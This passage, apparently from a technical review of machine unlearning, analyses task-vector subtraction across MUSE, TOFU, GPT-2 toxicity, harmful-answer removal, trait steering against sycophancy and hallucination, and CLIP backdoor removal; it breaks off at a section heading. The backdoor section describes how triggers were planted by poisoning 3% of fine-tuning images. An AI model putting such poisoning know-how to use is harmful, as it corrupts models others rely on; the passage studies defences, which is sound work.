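The MUSE procedure starts from the full model. If $\theta_{\text{re}}$ stands for the full model after further fine-tuning on the forget set, the full-model recipe is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{full}} - \lambda(\theta_{\text{re}} - \theta_{\text{full}})$$

Cai and colleagues instead use the base-model recipe, which subtracts $\lambda(\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_0)$, the change from fine-tuning the base model. They say it differs only slightly from the MUSE version and gives a purer vector for the forget set. Not all papers separate the two recipes. Ren and colleagues, for example, give a single formula in which the same model is both the starting point for fine-tuning and the model from which the vector is subtracted.

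The three-weight model from earlier illustrates the difference. The full model was (0.70, 0.10, 0.95), and the base-model recipe with $\lambda = 1$ turned it into (0.40, 0.10, 1.05). Suppose the full model has already learned most of the forget set, so further fine-tuning only moves it to (0.73, 0.10, 0.94). The task vector is then (0.03, 0.00, −0.01), and subtracting it once gives (0.67, 0.10, 0.96), which is close to the full model. Subtracting it ten times gives (0.40, 0.10, 1.05), the same result as the base-model recipe. The vector in this example has the right direction and is only too short, but in a real network the direction could differ too.

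The base-model recipe captures everything that the forget set teaches a model that hasn't been trained on it, including general behavior. A base model trained on questions about two invented authors has to learn the facts, the style of the answers, and the habit of giving confident biographical detail. The full model still needs that style and habit to answer questions about the 198 authors it should retain. Further training on the forget set teaches the full model less of this shared material, because it has already learned it. The full-model recipe may therefore give a more specific vector, but that vector may also be very small.

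### The base-model recipe on TOFU

Cai and colleagues trained the base model on the TOFU forget set for 20 epochs, long enough for it to converge, and subtracted the resulting vector with $\lambda = 1$. The table shows averages over the 1%, 5% and 10% tasks for two sizes of Llama-3.2.

| | Extraction, forget set | Extraction, retain set | Model utility | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, full model | 0.726 | 0.737 | 0.599 | −11.8 |
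| 1B, after subtraction | 0.059 | 0.207 | 0.495 | −6.2 |
| 1B, retrained model | 0.064 | 0.748 | 0.596 | 0 |
| 3B, full model | 0.899 | 0.884 | 0.666 | −14.0 |
| 3B, after subtraction | 0.058 | 0.304 | 0.612 | −5.3 |
| 3B, retrained model | 0.066 | 0.887 | 0.657 | 0 |

This time subtraction removed the target, and extraction from the forget set fell to about the retrained model's level at both sizes. But subtraction also removed most of what the model should have kept. In the 1B model, extraction from the retain set fell from 0.737 to 0.207.

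The larger the forget set, the more the model lost of everything it had learned in the same round of fine-tuning. With 1% of the data to forget, retain-set extraction after unlearning was 0.358 for the 1B model and 0.550 for the 3B model. The three-task averages imply that the 1B model averaged only about 0.13 on the 5% and 10% tasks.

The close match on forget-set extraction (0.059 against 0.064) is weak evidence that the edited model behaves like the retrained one. The score counts only exact completions, and a model never trained on the authors already scores near the bottom of the scale, so a model that has lost far too much will score about the same. Forget quality shows that the two models still behave differently. Cai and colleagues also find that, on the 5% and 10% tasks, the edited model's answers about the forgotten authors overlap with the reference answers much less than the retrained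 model's do, which means the edited model over-forgets the forget set itself relative to the retrained model.

Knowledge from pre-training survived much better. The edited models still did well on real authors and world facts, and a classifier that detects gibberish rated their answers as highly as those of the retrained model. The utility score alone therefore hides most of the damage. It fell by only 0.10 in the 1B model, while retain-set extraction fell by more than two thirds, because the retain set supplies only a third of the score.

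Plain subtraction performed within the range of existing methods. The best training-based method in the comparison combines further training on the retain set with negative preference optimisation, a more stable variant of gradient ascent. On the 1B model, its utility of 0.493 was almost the same as subtraction's. Its retain-set extraction (0.316) and forget quality (−3.5) were better, but its forget-set extraction (0.122) was worse. Gradient ascent alone reduced utility to 0.199.

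A smaller coefficient would reduce the damage. Cai and colleagues multiplied the whole vector by a constant below 1 and found that a well-chosen constant gave reasonable forget quality, but that small changes to it made a large difference. Their own fix gives each weight its own multiplier. So $\lambda = 1$ is too large for the base-model recipe, although it appears to have been far too small for the full-model recipe on MUSE.

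### Why subtraction failed on MUSE

An obvious explanation is that the full model had nothing left to learn. Fine-tuning a language model minimises $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The derivative of this loss with respect to the model's raw score for that token is $p - 1$. When $p$ is 0.1 the derivative is −0.9, and when $p$ is 0.99 it is −0.01, so a nearly memorised token contributes about 90 times less to the gradient. A model that reproduces Harry Potter almost perfectly would get very small gradients from further training on it, and the task vector would be short. It might also be uninformative, because random variation between batches of text could outweigh the remaining signal.

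Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, apply the same reasoning to the opposite case, where $p$ is low. They write the gradient as proportional to $-\nabla p / p$, so it can become large, which they use to explain why subtraction does extra damage when earlier removals have already partly erased the data. They also prove, for a simple logistic model, that the fine-tuning behind a task vector converges, while gradient ascent moves the weights without limit. If the explanation for MUSE is right, this convergence makes subtraction stable but also makes it ineffective against memorised text.

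The CLIP results fit this account, since subtraction removed least where fine-tuning had improved accuracy least. But for MUSE the account remains an inference. Lee and colleagues report neither the length of their task vectors nor the size of the gradients, and several results count against it:

- The news model was far from perfect recall. It scored 58.4, which left a great deal for ten more epochs to teach, and subtraction failed there as well.
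- Popular optimisers weaken the link between small gradients and short vectors. Lee and colleagues used AdamW for their gradient-based methods, and optimisers of this family rescale each step by the recent size of the gradient. If they used it for the task vector too, small gradients would not necessarily have meant small steps, though the steps could still have been mostly noise.
- Image classifiers that have fitted their training data still yield useful vectors, as when Kim and colleagues removed a whole class from their CIFAR-10 classifier.

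The strongest evidence comes from another method in the MUSE comparison, called Who's Harry Potter. It uses a further-trained copy of the full model made in the same way, but it extrapolates from the two models' output probabilities and leaves the weights alone:

$$p_{\text{new}} = p_{\text{full}} - \alpha\,(p_{\text{re}} - p_{\text{full}})$$

On news, with $\alpha = 4$, the method reduced verbatim recall from 58.4 to 19.7, about the level of the retrained model, although knowledge recall on the retain set fell by almost half. The further-trained copy must therefore have differed from the full model in a way that was informative about the articles. On books, the method needed $\alpha = 256$ to bring recall down to 18.0, as one would expect if the full model already predicted the text almost perfectly. If the full model gives a token a probability of 0.995 and the copy raises it to 0.999,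 only a very large multiplier can turn the difference of 0.004 into forgetting. The lack of room to learn is therefore plausibly part of the problem on books, but it is a poor explanation for the results on news.

The rival explanation is that the vector was usable but the coefficient was wrong. Lee and colleagues' formula subtracts the vector once, which can have little effect, as the three-weight example shows. But their appendix lists a selected value of $2^9$, or 512, for the task vector on both datasets. If 512 was the multiplier, the coefficient was not too small, and the vector must have been extremely short to leave the model unharmed. That is hard to believe on news, where the same kind of further training changed the outputs enough for a factor of 4 to suppress the articles. The reported results seem more likely to come from a much smaller multiplier or some other problem in the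 implementation. The paper's rule for choosing the value doesn't settle this, because it compares the edited model's retain score with the retrained model's, and on books the full model scored below the retrained model even before unlearning.

Nor does starting from the full model always fail. Wuerkaixi and colleagues used the full-model recipe as a baseline on TOFU with Phi-1.5, a small language model from Microsoft, and asked it to forget four authors at a time. Before the first removal, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones was 0.961, so it had nearly memorised them. Subtraction reduced the overlap to 0.396, close to the 0.35 that they treat as sufficient. Utility fell from 0.524 to 0.483, one of the better results among the methods that forgot as much. (It was down to 0.296 after five such requests.)

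| | Data and model | Vector starts from | Score on the forget set | Score on what should survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | MUSE books, ICLM 7B | Full model | Verbatim recall, 99.8 to 99.7 | Knowledge recall, 66.9 to 64.7 |
| Zhou and colleagues | MUSE books, ICLM 7B | Full model | Verbatim recall, 99.7 to 98.9 | Knowledge recall, 69.4 to 67.2 |
| Wuerkaixi and colleagues | TOFU, 4 authors, Phi-1.5 | Full model | Answer overlap, 0.961 to 0.396 | Utility, 0.524 to 0.483 |
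| Cai and colleagues | TOFU, 2 authors, Llama-3.2 1B | Base model | Extraction, 0.743 to 0.081 | Utility, 0.599 to 0.556 |

On these small TOFU requests, both recipes reduce the model's utility by 7% to 8%. The comparison is rough, because the models differ and Wuerkaixi and colleagues add a test to their utility score. Still, it provides no evidence that the starting weights determine whether subtraction works.

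Wuerkaixi and colleagues also removed Harry Potter text from Llama-2 7B with an extended version of the full-model recipe, which softens the training targets and restricts which weights can change. They treated three of the novels as successive unlearning requests. Average overlap with the original text fell from 0.982 to 0.179, and overlap on the retain set fell from 0.694 to 0.459. The loss on the retain set was large, but a useful vector can evidently be built from the full model even when that model recalls the text almost perfectly.

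A third explanation concerns the kind of information being removed. The survey *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024) describes task vectors as unable to remove discrete facts or specific sequences of tokens, and better suited to broad changes in behaviour. Taken literally, that is too strong, because subtraction did stop the model from giving the facts about the forgotten authors in both TOFU experiments. A weaker claim, that subtraction has trouble removing only the targeted facts, fits the evidence well, because the model in Cai and colleagues' experiment also lost most of the facts about the other authors.

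A clean test would keep the model, data and optimiser the same, build one vector from each starting point, record both lengths, and try the whole range of $\lambda$ on each. None of the experiments above does this. MUSE and the TOFU experiments of Cai and colleagues differ in model size, kind of text and number of epochs, as well as in starting weights. When Cai and colleagues trained their forget-only model on MUSE, they also raised the learning rate tenfold, to $10^{-4}$. They report that their per-weight version works there, but because the learning rate changed too, the result can't isolate the effect of the starting point.

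### When no base model exists

The base-model recipe suits data that a model learned during fine-tuning. Wuerkaixi and colleagues give the example of a blogging website that trains a language model on its users' posts and later has to delete some of those posts. The company started from an existing model, so it can go back to that model's weights, train them on the deleted posts and subtract the change.

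Much of the legal pressure concerns pre-training data, and developers rarely have usable starting weights that were not trained on it. Newspaper articles and novels may be scattered through the text on which a developer trained the model from random weights. An early checkpoint from the same run may already have been trained on some of them, and it would also lack most of the model's later abilities. A model that another company trained on different data would not work either, because its weights do not correspond position by position to those of the first model, even if the architecture is the same.

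That leaves the full-model recipe as the direct option. *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) uses it as a baseline, fine-tuning the original model on the text to forget and subtracting the whole change, with no coefficient to adjust. This fixes $\lambda$ at 1, which is risky as a general setting because the two recipes behaved so differently at that value.

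Unmerge, the method of Tang and colleagues, needs no further training on the forget set because it works from the full model's own weight changes. For an image classifier trained from scratch, they set the starting weights to zero, so the network's entire weights serve as the task vector. On CIFAR-100, their best version scored 0.991 on a scale where 1 means the same accuracies as the retrained model. They acknowledge that their theory assumes fine-tuning and applies only loosely to training from scratch. Their preliminary language-model result comes from TOFU with a 3B Llama, where a base model is available. It reached a forget quality of 0.13 (the p-value, not its logarithm) and a utility of 0.630, compared with 0.650 for the retrained model. TOFU cannot test whether starting weights of zero would work for a language model's pre-training data.

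The full-model recipe also captures something different when the forget set comes from pre-training data. The MUSE models had just been trained on the forget set several times, and one of them could reproduce it. A large model has usually memorised only a small part of its pre-training text, so fine-tuning it further on a novel would still teach it a lot, and the task vector would not necessarily be short. But much of that vector would reflect passages the model was memorising for the first time. Subtracting it relies on the same assumption as subtracting a cars task vector from CLIP, that reversing what the model has just learned also removes what it learned earlier.

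## Removing a behaviour compared with removing facts

A task vector moves a model in one direction in weight space, whatever the forget set contains. But forget sets vary widely in how much their examples have in common.

| Target | Example | What the examples share |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Reading text in photographs | The ability itself |
| Class | All pictures of horses | The look of one kind of thing |
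| Behaviour | Insulting people | A manner that fits almost any topic |
| Body of text | The Harry Potter novels | Characters and style, though every passage is different |
| Single record | One person's home address | Little beyond the format of an address |

A simplified model of fine-tuning shows why this should matter. Suppose each of $n$ examples changes the weights by $s + e_i$, where $s$ is the same for all of them and $e_i$ is specific to example $i$. The task vector is then

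$$\tau = n s + \sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

The length of the summed shared parts grows with $n$, but the specific parts point in unrelated directions, so the length of their sum grows only with $\sqrt{n}$. If each $e_i$ has length 1 and $s$ has length 0.1, then 400 examples produce a shared part of length 40 and a specific part of length 20. When the target is a behaviour, the shared part is what the user wants to remove, but when the target is 400 separate facts, the shared part is mostly style and format, which the model also needs for the facts it should keep. A coefficient small enough to preserve that style and format will barely weaken any single fact.

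Real fine-tuning isn't additive, so this is only a rough guide. It suggests the hypothesis that subtraction removes behaviours more cleanly than facts, because a behaviour is common to many inputs while a fact is tied to few.

### Toxic language in GPT-2

Ilharco and colleagues tested subtraction on GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model. They fine-tuned it on online comments from the Civil Comments dataset that had toxicity scores above 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. After subtracting the task vector, they sampled 1,000 texts from the model and rated their toxicity with Detoxify, an automatic classifier. For the control task, they measured perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of encyclopedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each correct token, so lower is better.

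| | Toxic texts | Average toxicity score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 Large | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 0.56 | 16.6 |
| Subtraction | 0.8% | 0.01 | 16.9 |
| Random vector | 4.8% | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 0.03 | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0% | 0.45 | above 10¹⁰ |

Subtracting the task vector cut toxic output to a sixth and raised perplexity by half a point. Subtracting a random vector had no effect, so the direction of the edit matters here as it did in CLIP. Gradient ascent produced no toxic texts, but only because it destroyed the model's ability to write. Fine-tuning on polite comments, a simple alternative, came fairly close to subtraction. It produced 18 toxic texts in 1,000 against 8, a gap only slightly larger than chance could explain.

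Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*, repeated the experiment with adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the model unchanged. The most common kind, LoRA, adds $BAx$ to a layer's output for input $x$, where $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices. Reversing the sign of every weight would have no effect, because $(-B)(-A) = BA$, so they reversed only $B$. They also tried (IA)³, an even smaller adapter that multiplies some of the model's internal signals by learned factors. They reversed each factor $l$ by replacing it with $2 - l$, so 1.2 becomes 0.8.

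| | Toxic texts after training on toxic comments | Toxic texts after subtraction | Perplexity after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 50.2% | 2.0% | 16.94 |
| LoRA, $\lambda = 1$ | 34.3% | 0.1% | 16.67 |
| (IA)³, $\lambda = 0.6$ | 20.5% | 0.9% | 16.92 |

The unedited model scored 5.8% and 16.44 in their measurements. Both adapters learned toxicity less thoroughly than full fine-tuning did, yet removed more of it. Across CLIP's datasets, by contrast, larger gains from fine-tuning went with more forgetting. Zhang and colleagues suspect that adapters disturb unrelated abilities less because they change far fewer weights.

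The method also worked on a model trained to follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues continued training Alpaca-LoRA, a version of Meta's LLaMA, on 26,792 pairs of instructions and toxic replies, then subtracted 0.4 times the resulting change in weights. On 100 toxic instructions, the share of toxic replies fell from 20% to 6%. On 100 ordinary instructions, GPT-4's rating of the replies' helpfulness fell from 7.87 to 7.63. Human judges preferred the edited model's reply 27% of the time and the original's 31%, and rated the rest as ties. This was the full-model recipe, since the vector started from the model being edited.

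### Harmful answers in larger models

Plain subtraction worked much less well on harmful advice. In *Towards Safer Large Language Models through Machine Unlearning*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pre-trained OPT 2.7B, Llama-2 7B and Llama-2 13B on harmful questions with harmful answers, then subtracted the change once from each model. GPT-4 judged whether the models' answers were harmful, both on harmful questions from the forget set and on new ones.

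Their remedy, Selective Knowledge negation Unlearning (SKU), also ends with a single subtraction, but it trains the harmful copy differently. The copy learns the harmful answer to each harmful question, as before, and also several harmful answers taken at random from other questions. On ordinary questions, another loss term pushes the copy's predictions away from the original model's. Subtraction should then reverse this push and protect ordinary answers.

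| | Harmful answers, new questions: original | Plain subtraction | SKU | Perplexity, ordinary questions: original | Plain subtraction | SKU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 58% | 23.5% | 4% | 31.5 | 37.6 | 25.5 |
| Llama-2 7B | 55% | 39% | 3.5% | 19.8 | 72.2 | 24.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 56.5% | 38% | 4% | 19.5 | 26.4 | 24.3 |

A larger coefficient would probably not have made plain subtraction work on Llama-2 7B. Perplexity on ordinary questions had already more than tripled, and 39% of the answers to new questions were still harmful.

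Almost all of SKU's advantage came from the random answers. On the forget-set questions, plain subtraction left Llama-2 7B giving harmful answers 35% of the time. Adding only the term for ordinary questions lowered this to 28.5%, and adding only the random answers lowered it to 5.5%. Liu and colleagues attribute the benefit to greater diversity in what the copy learns. The simplified model above suggests a more specific explanation. When one question appears with many unrelated harmful answers, the copy gains little from linking the question to any particular answer, so it learns the general behaviour of giving harmful answers rather than a set of harmful facts. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

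SKU's effect on ordinary answers is harder to judge. Perplexity stayed low, so the edited model still writes fluently, but its answers no longer match the original model's. On BLEURT, which measures how close the two models' answers are in meaning, the Llama-2 7B score dropped from 0.850 to −1.211, hardly better than the −1.341 after plain subtraction.

### Subtracting two opposed fine-tunes

Two groups of researchers pointed out that a vector from toxic text also contains correct information about language and narrative, according to the survey *Model Merging in LLMs, MLLMs, and Beyond* (2024). One of their methods, from *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (2023), trains a good and a bad adapter for LLaMA-7B, extracts the part of the bad adapter that represents the deficiency, and subtracts only that part from the good one.

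In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) separate what a toxic task vector shares with other task vectors from what is unique to it. For each layer, they project onto the space spanned by each vector's weight matrix and keep the directions that all the projections leave nearly unchanged. They treat the part of the toxic vector in those directions as shared knowledge and subtract only the rest. They report that subtracting the whole vector lowered performance on general knowledge and reasoning, while subtracting only the unique part preserved that performance and reduced toxicity on the ToxiGen benchmark by 47%.

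Contrastive weight steering, which Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger proposed in 2025, cancels the shared part with a second fine-tune. One copy of the model trains on answers that show a trait and another on answers that avoid it. If their weights are $\theta_+$ and $\theta_-$, the edit that suppresses the trait is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 - \lambda(\theta_+ - \theta_-)$$

Both copies learn to answer the same questions in the same format, so subtracting one from the other should cancel much of that learning. Developers can also use such differences to add traits. In *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues use models trained on contrasting styles to set how strongly a base model writes in one of them.

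*Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* (Perin, Boscaini and colleagues, 2026) compared contrastive steering with plain task vectors on two chat models, Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B. The traits tested were evil, hallucination (making things up) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In each test, a system prompt (a standing instruction) told the model to show the trait, and another language model scored the trait in its answers from 0 to 100. Side effects were measurable on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

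| | Trait: no edit | Plain vector | Contrastive | GSM8K: no edit | Plain vector | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 95.4 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 77.1 | 75.9 | 77.2 |
| Llama, hallucination | 97.5 | 26.0 | 3.3 | 77.1 | 75.6 | 0.3 |
| Llama, sycophancy | 92.1 | 32.3 | 24.9 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 77.6 |
| Qwen, evil | 69.9 | 24.5 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 79.7 | 15.7 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 79.9 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 78.5 | 76.7 | 74.6 |
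| Qwen, sycophancy | 64.7 | 10.5 | 5.8 | 78.5 | 79.8 | 80.4 |

Contrastive steering suppressed every trait more strongly than a plain vector, but in two of the six cases it ruined the model's ability to do school mathematics. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only slightly, from 68.3 to 64.2 for the affected Llama model and from 71.8 to 70.9 for the affected Qwen model.

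The comparison is not quite fair to either method. Perin and colleagues chose each coefficient for adding the trait, taking the one that gave the highest trait score while the text stayed coherent. They then reversed its sign without first checking that it was safe for subtraction. They describe a search over eleven coefficients for contrastive steering but no search for plain vectors. A smaller coefficient might have avoided the collapse in mathematics, though perhaps with weaker suppression of the trait.

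Perin and colleagues' own method gives the clearest evidence that a behaviour can be a single direction. It requires no fine-tuning. They run the model on answers with and without the trait, average its internal activity over each group, and take the difference, a vector $\bar{s}$ after scaling to length 1. They then edit one weight matrix in each of 6 to 17 layers by a multiple of

$$\Delta W = \bar{s}\,q^\top$$

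where they compute $q$ from the matrix itself and its average input. For any input $x$, this edit changes the layer's output by $(q \cdot x)\,\bar{s}$, which always lies along $\bar{s}$. Subtracting it reduced the evil and hallucination scores to below 2 in both models, and sycophancy to 14.6 in Llama and 3.1 in Qwen. In five of the six cases GSM8K either rose or fell by less than one point, and in the other it fell by 5.9 points.

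Such a crude edit can suppress a trait because doing so requires roughly the same change on every input. It could hardly remove the birthplaces of twenty authors, because each birthplace requires a different change on a different question. Weight edits can target individual facts (Perin and colleagues cite two methods, ROME and MEMIT), but such an edit has to change the model's output for one subject without changing it for others.

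However, the traits were not fully separate. Subtracting the hallucination edit from Qwen also reduced its evil score from 69.9 to 0.02 and its sycophancy score from 64.7 to 6.6. In Llama, subtracting the evil edit left the hallucination score at 93.8. The spillover in Qwen looks beneficial because all three traits are unwanted, but the same drop in a trait worth keeping would count as severe damage.

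### Backdoors and wrong labels in image models

Image models allow a more controlled test, because researchers can plant the target themselves and choose how similar its examples are. Mozafari and colleagues call the similarity among corrupted examples regularity. A backdoor is extremely regular, since one trigger always leads to one answer. Random wrong labels are close to the opposite extreme, since knowing that one cat is labelled "truck" doesn't help predict the next cat's label.

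In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025), Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues planted backdoors in CLIP by altering 3% of its fine-tuning images. The trigger was a small square patch, a faint layer of noise or a slight warping of the picture. They then fine-tuned the backdoored model on 2,000 more images with the trigger and the attacker's label, and subtracted the resulting change in weights. Across three datasets and all three triggers, this reduced the attack's success rate on triggered images from more than 91% to less than 2%, and the model kept about 96% of its accuracy on clean images.

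The vector also worked on models other than the one it came from. Abdelraheem and colleagues took vectors from a model trained on ImageNet and subtracted them from one trained on SUN397, where the same trigger led to a different wrong label. For the patch trigger, the attack's success rate fell from 91.2% to 1.0%, and clean accuracy fell from 74.8% to 69.3%. For the noise trigger, the success rate fell from 99.9% to 5.1%, but clean accuracy fell more than it did with the patch, from 74.8% to 62.9%. The vector evidently encodes something general about reacting to the trigger. In a separate experiment on CLIP with image captions, larger forget sets gave no clear improvement, as one would expect if every example teaches the model the same thing.

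These results also weaken one explanation for why subtraction failed on MUSE, which is that the full model had already learned the text too well. Some of the backdoored models already gave the attacker's answer on more than 99.9% of triggered images, yet further training on such images still produced a vector that worked when subtracted.

Wrong labels pose a harder problem for the hypothesis. Mozafari and colleagues trained models on data with random label errors until the models had memorised nearly all of them. They then fine-tuned each model on a small set of new, randomly mislabelled images and subtracted the resulting change in weights. Because the model had not seen these images before, the vector could not contain the particular errors the model had memorised. Subtracting it still restored much of the lost accuracy, though the amount depended on pre-training. The table shows test accuracy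 on CIFAR-10 when 40% of the training labels were wrong.

| | Trained with wrong labels | After subtraction | Trained without the mislabelled images | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, random starting weights | 60.0% | 65.8% | 87.4% | 21% |
| ViT-B/16, pre-trained on ImageNet | 72.7% | 81.6% | 93.7% | 42% |
| ViT-B/16, pre-trained as CLIP | 76.2% | 95.5% | 98.5% | 87% |

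The first row differs from the others in architecture as well as starting weights, but Mozafari and colleagues found the same trend when they varied only the pre-training of ResNet models. They attribute it to weight disentanglement, which pre-training seems to produce. The networks without pre-training were also more fragile. Subtracting a random vector of the same size reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-18 in the table to 9.9%, no better than guessing. Rival methods, including fine-tuning on correctly labelled images, also recovered less of the loss in these networks, so subtraction is not the only method that depends on pre-training.

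Subtraction seems to have weakened the model's reliance on memorised exceptions in general, including some that were correctly labelled, rather than erasing thousands of unrelated memories. Fine-tuning on random labels makes a model behave almost like a random guesser, whichever labels are drawn, and the vector can capture this common effect. Mozafari and colleagues average two vectors from the same images with different random labels, which should weaken whatever is specific to either draw. Plots of the model's internal features support the idea of a general effect, since the clusters for different classes merged during training on wrong labels and separated again as the subtraction grew stronger. Many of the correctly labelled training images whose predictions changed first were ambiguous or unusual.

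### How far the hypothesis holds

The results support one part of the hypothesis well, that subtraction removes what the forget examples have in common. The effect carried over to new harmful questions, new images with the same trigger and even a new target label. Random answers improved SKU, and Mozafari and colleagues corrected their models even with random labels. The failures on facts also fit this part of the hypothesis. In TOFU, subtraction removed what the model knew about the chosen authors along with much of what it knew about the others, and in classifiers it could not selectively remove a random set of training images.

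Subtraction may affect facts and behaviours in the same way, since in both cases its effect spreads from the forget set to similar inputs. This spread is the purpose of the edit when removing toxicity, but it is damage on TOFU, where the similar inputs are questions about authors the model should still know.

Behaviours are not always easier to remove than facts. After plain subtraction, more than a third of Llama-2's answers were still harmful, and two chat models still had hallucination scores of 26 and 34. Removing two to four authors in TOFU, however, reduced the model's utility by only 7% to 8%. Some targets also involve both facts and behaviour, since a model that explains how to make a weapon needs both the facts and a tendency to share them. A fall in harmful answers doesn't show whether the edit removed the facts or the tendency.

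Differences in measurement could also produce much of the apparent gap. Toxicity in GPT-2 was already rare, and it fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, a drop of about 1.8 in the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If a model gave a memorised answer with probability 0.99, the same drop would leave that probability at 0.94, and subtraction would appear to have failed on a test of recall. This does not explain the results of Perin and colleagues, whose models began with trait scores of 65 to 98, but it does make the GPT-2 result weaker evidence of what subtraction can do to firmly memorised facts.

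The checks for damage also differ. Studies of facts test close neighbours of the target, such as the other invented authors, and compare the results with those of a retrained model. The GPT-2 studies tested encyclopedia text, which has little in common with angry comments. A comparable test would use blunt but civil argument on the same subjects, or check whether the model can still recognise an insult and explain why it offends. The ordinary instructions used by Zhang and colleagues come closer to this, and the edited model did slightly worse on them. A TOFU model would also appear almost unharmed if it were judged only on the fluency of its text.

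Researchers could separate these explanations by teaching a model a set of invented facts and an artificial habit, such as ending every answer with a proverb, in the same round of fine-tuning. They could then subtract each separately and compare the results with models retrained without it. Both targets would need the same number of examples, equally strong initial learning, and tests on closely related facts or habits. If subtraction still removed the habit more cleanly, the kind of target would explain the difference. If the gap disappeared, the advantage of behaviours would have come largely from the tests.

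## Sparsity: how few weights need to change

If few weights carry the unwanted knowledge, a small edit could remove it with little risk to anything else. Kim and colleagues' sign-consensus vectors changed only 5–10% of CLIP's weights, which seems to support that premise. But an element of a task vector can be zero or negligible for reasons unrelated to the forget set.

| Why the element is zero or negligible | Example | What a high share of such elements reflects |
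|---|---|---|
| Training never changed the weight | The developer froze that layer, or each change was too small for the number format | The training set-up |
| The change is too small to matter | Deleting it leaves the model's behaviour the same | Redundancy in the vector |
| Somebody masked it on purpose | Sign consensus sets it to zero | The masking rule |

Even a deliberate mask is evidence about where knowledge sits only if it works better than a random mask of the same size.

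### Sign consensus in CLIP

The 5–10% figure counts frozen weights as unchanged. Kim and colleagues froze CLIP's attention layers, which pass information between parts of the image, so a single task vector for ViT-B/32 was 47.55% zeros before any merging. The table gives their results on Cars. Its third column excludes the frozen weights by dividing the share of surviving elements by the 52.45% of weights that training could change.

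| Copies merged | Zeros | Trainable weights whose signs all agree | Agreement expected by chance | Accuracy on Cars after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.1% | 43.7% | 6.25% | 30.5% |
| 10 | 84.9% | 28.8% | 0.2% | 26.6% |
| 20 | 88.8% | 21.4% | 0.0002% | 26.1% |
| 30 | 90.3% | 18.4% | below 0.000001% | 27.4% |

The chance column assumes that each sign is an independent coin toss. Each of the other $n-1$ copies then matches the first with probability one half, so all $n$ agree with probability $2^{1-n}$. Observed agreement is far higher, with 22.9% of elements surviving at $n=5$ and 15.1% at $n=10$, even when the denominator includes the frozen weights.

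However, the copies would agree more often than coin tosses whatever the images showed. They start from the same weights, train on the same images with the same loss, and share weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. A stricter baseline would add copies fine-tuned on other datasets, because an element that moves the same way for cars, digits and satellite photographs probably reflects fine-tuning in general.

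The figures are also evidence against a sharp division between weights that carry the target and weights that don't. If a fixed core always agreed and the remaining signs were coin tosses, the result for five copies would imply a core of about 40% of the trainable weights. Agreement would then stay at about 40% as copies were added, but it fell to 28.8% with ten copies and 18.4% with thirty. Weights seem to vary by degree in how consistently their signs agree, and the size of the surviving set depends on the number of copies trained.

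The mask also favours large changes. Suppose a weight's change varies randomly across copies, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\mu = 2\sigma$, each copy has the majority sign about 98% of the time, and thirty copies all agree about half the time. If $\mu = 0.5\sigma$, all thirty agree about once in 64,000 cases. Keeping the largest elements of the averaged vector might select many of the same weights, but Kim and colleagues' ablations don't compare the mask with that method or with a random mask of equal size.

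The elements that survive the mask, about a tenth of the weights, hold most of what the model learned in fine-tuning. Adding the merged vector to CLIP, instead of subtracting it, raised accuracy on Cars from 59.6% to 87.1%, compared with 87.2% for the unmasked average. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by 5.0 points with the mask and by 11.4 points without it. On DTD, the masked vector raised accuracy slightly less than the unmasked one, but it again lowered ImageNet accuracy much less.

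Kim and colleagues' experiment can't show whether higher sparsity itself improves unlearning, as they suggest, because merging more copies both adds zeros and averages out noise. On Cars, forgetting stopped improving after about 15 copies while the share of zeros kept rising. Two other merging methods also show that zeros are not enough. MagMax, which keeps the largest value of each element, has exactly as many zeros as a single vector but left accuracy on Cars at 35.6%, against 29.0% for the single vector. TIES-Merging, which trims small elements and settles sign conflicts by vote, has a few more zeros than a single vector and also forgot less, leaving accuracy at 34.0%.

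Shallow layers, which process the image first, had more zeros than deep ones. In ViT-B/32 the share was 73.4% in the first four layers, 68.4% in the middle four and 62.9% in the last four. In ViT-L/14 it fell from 83.5% to 73.3%. Kim and colleagues suggest that shallow layers hold general knowledge that fine-tuning distorts differently under different settings, while deep layers hold knowledge specific to the task. (The captions say these figures come from 30 models, but layers with 63–73% zeros can hardly produce an overall share of 90.3%. They fit the 77.1% for five models much better.)

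### Are the selected weights special?

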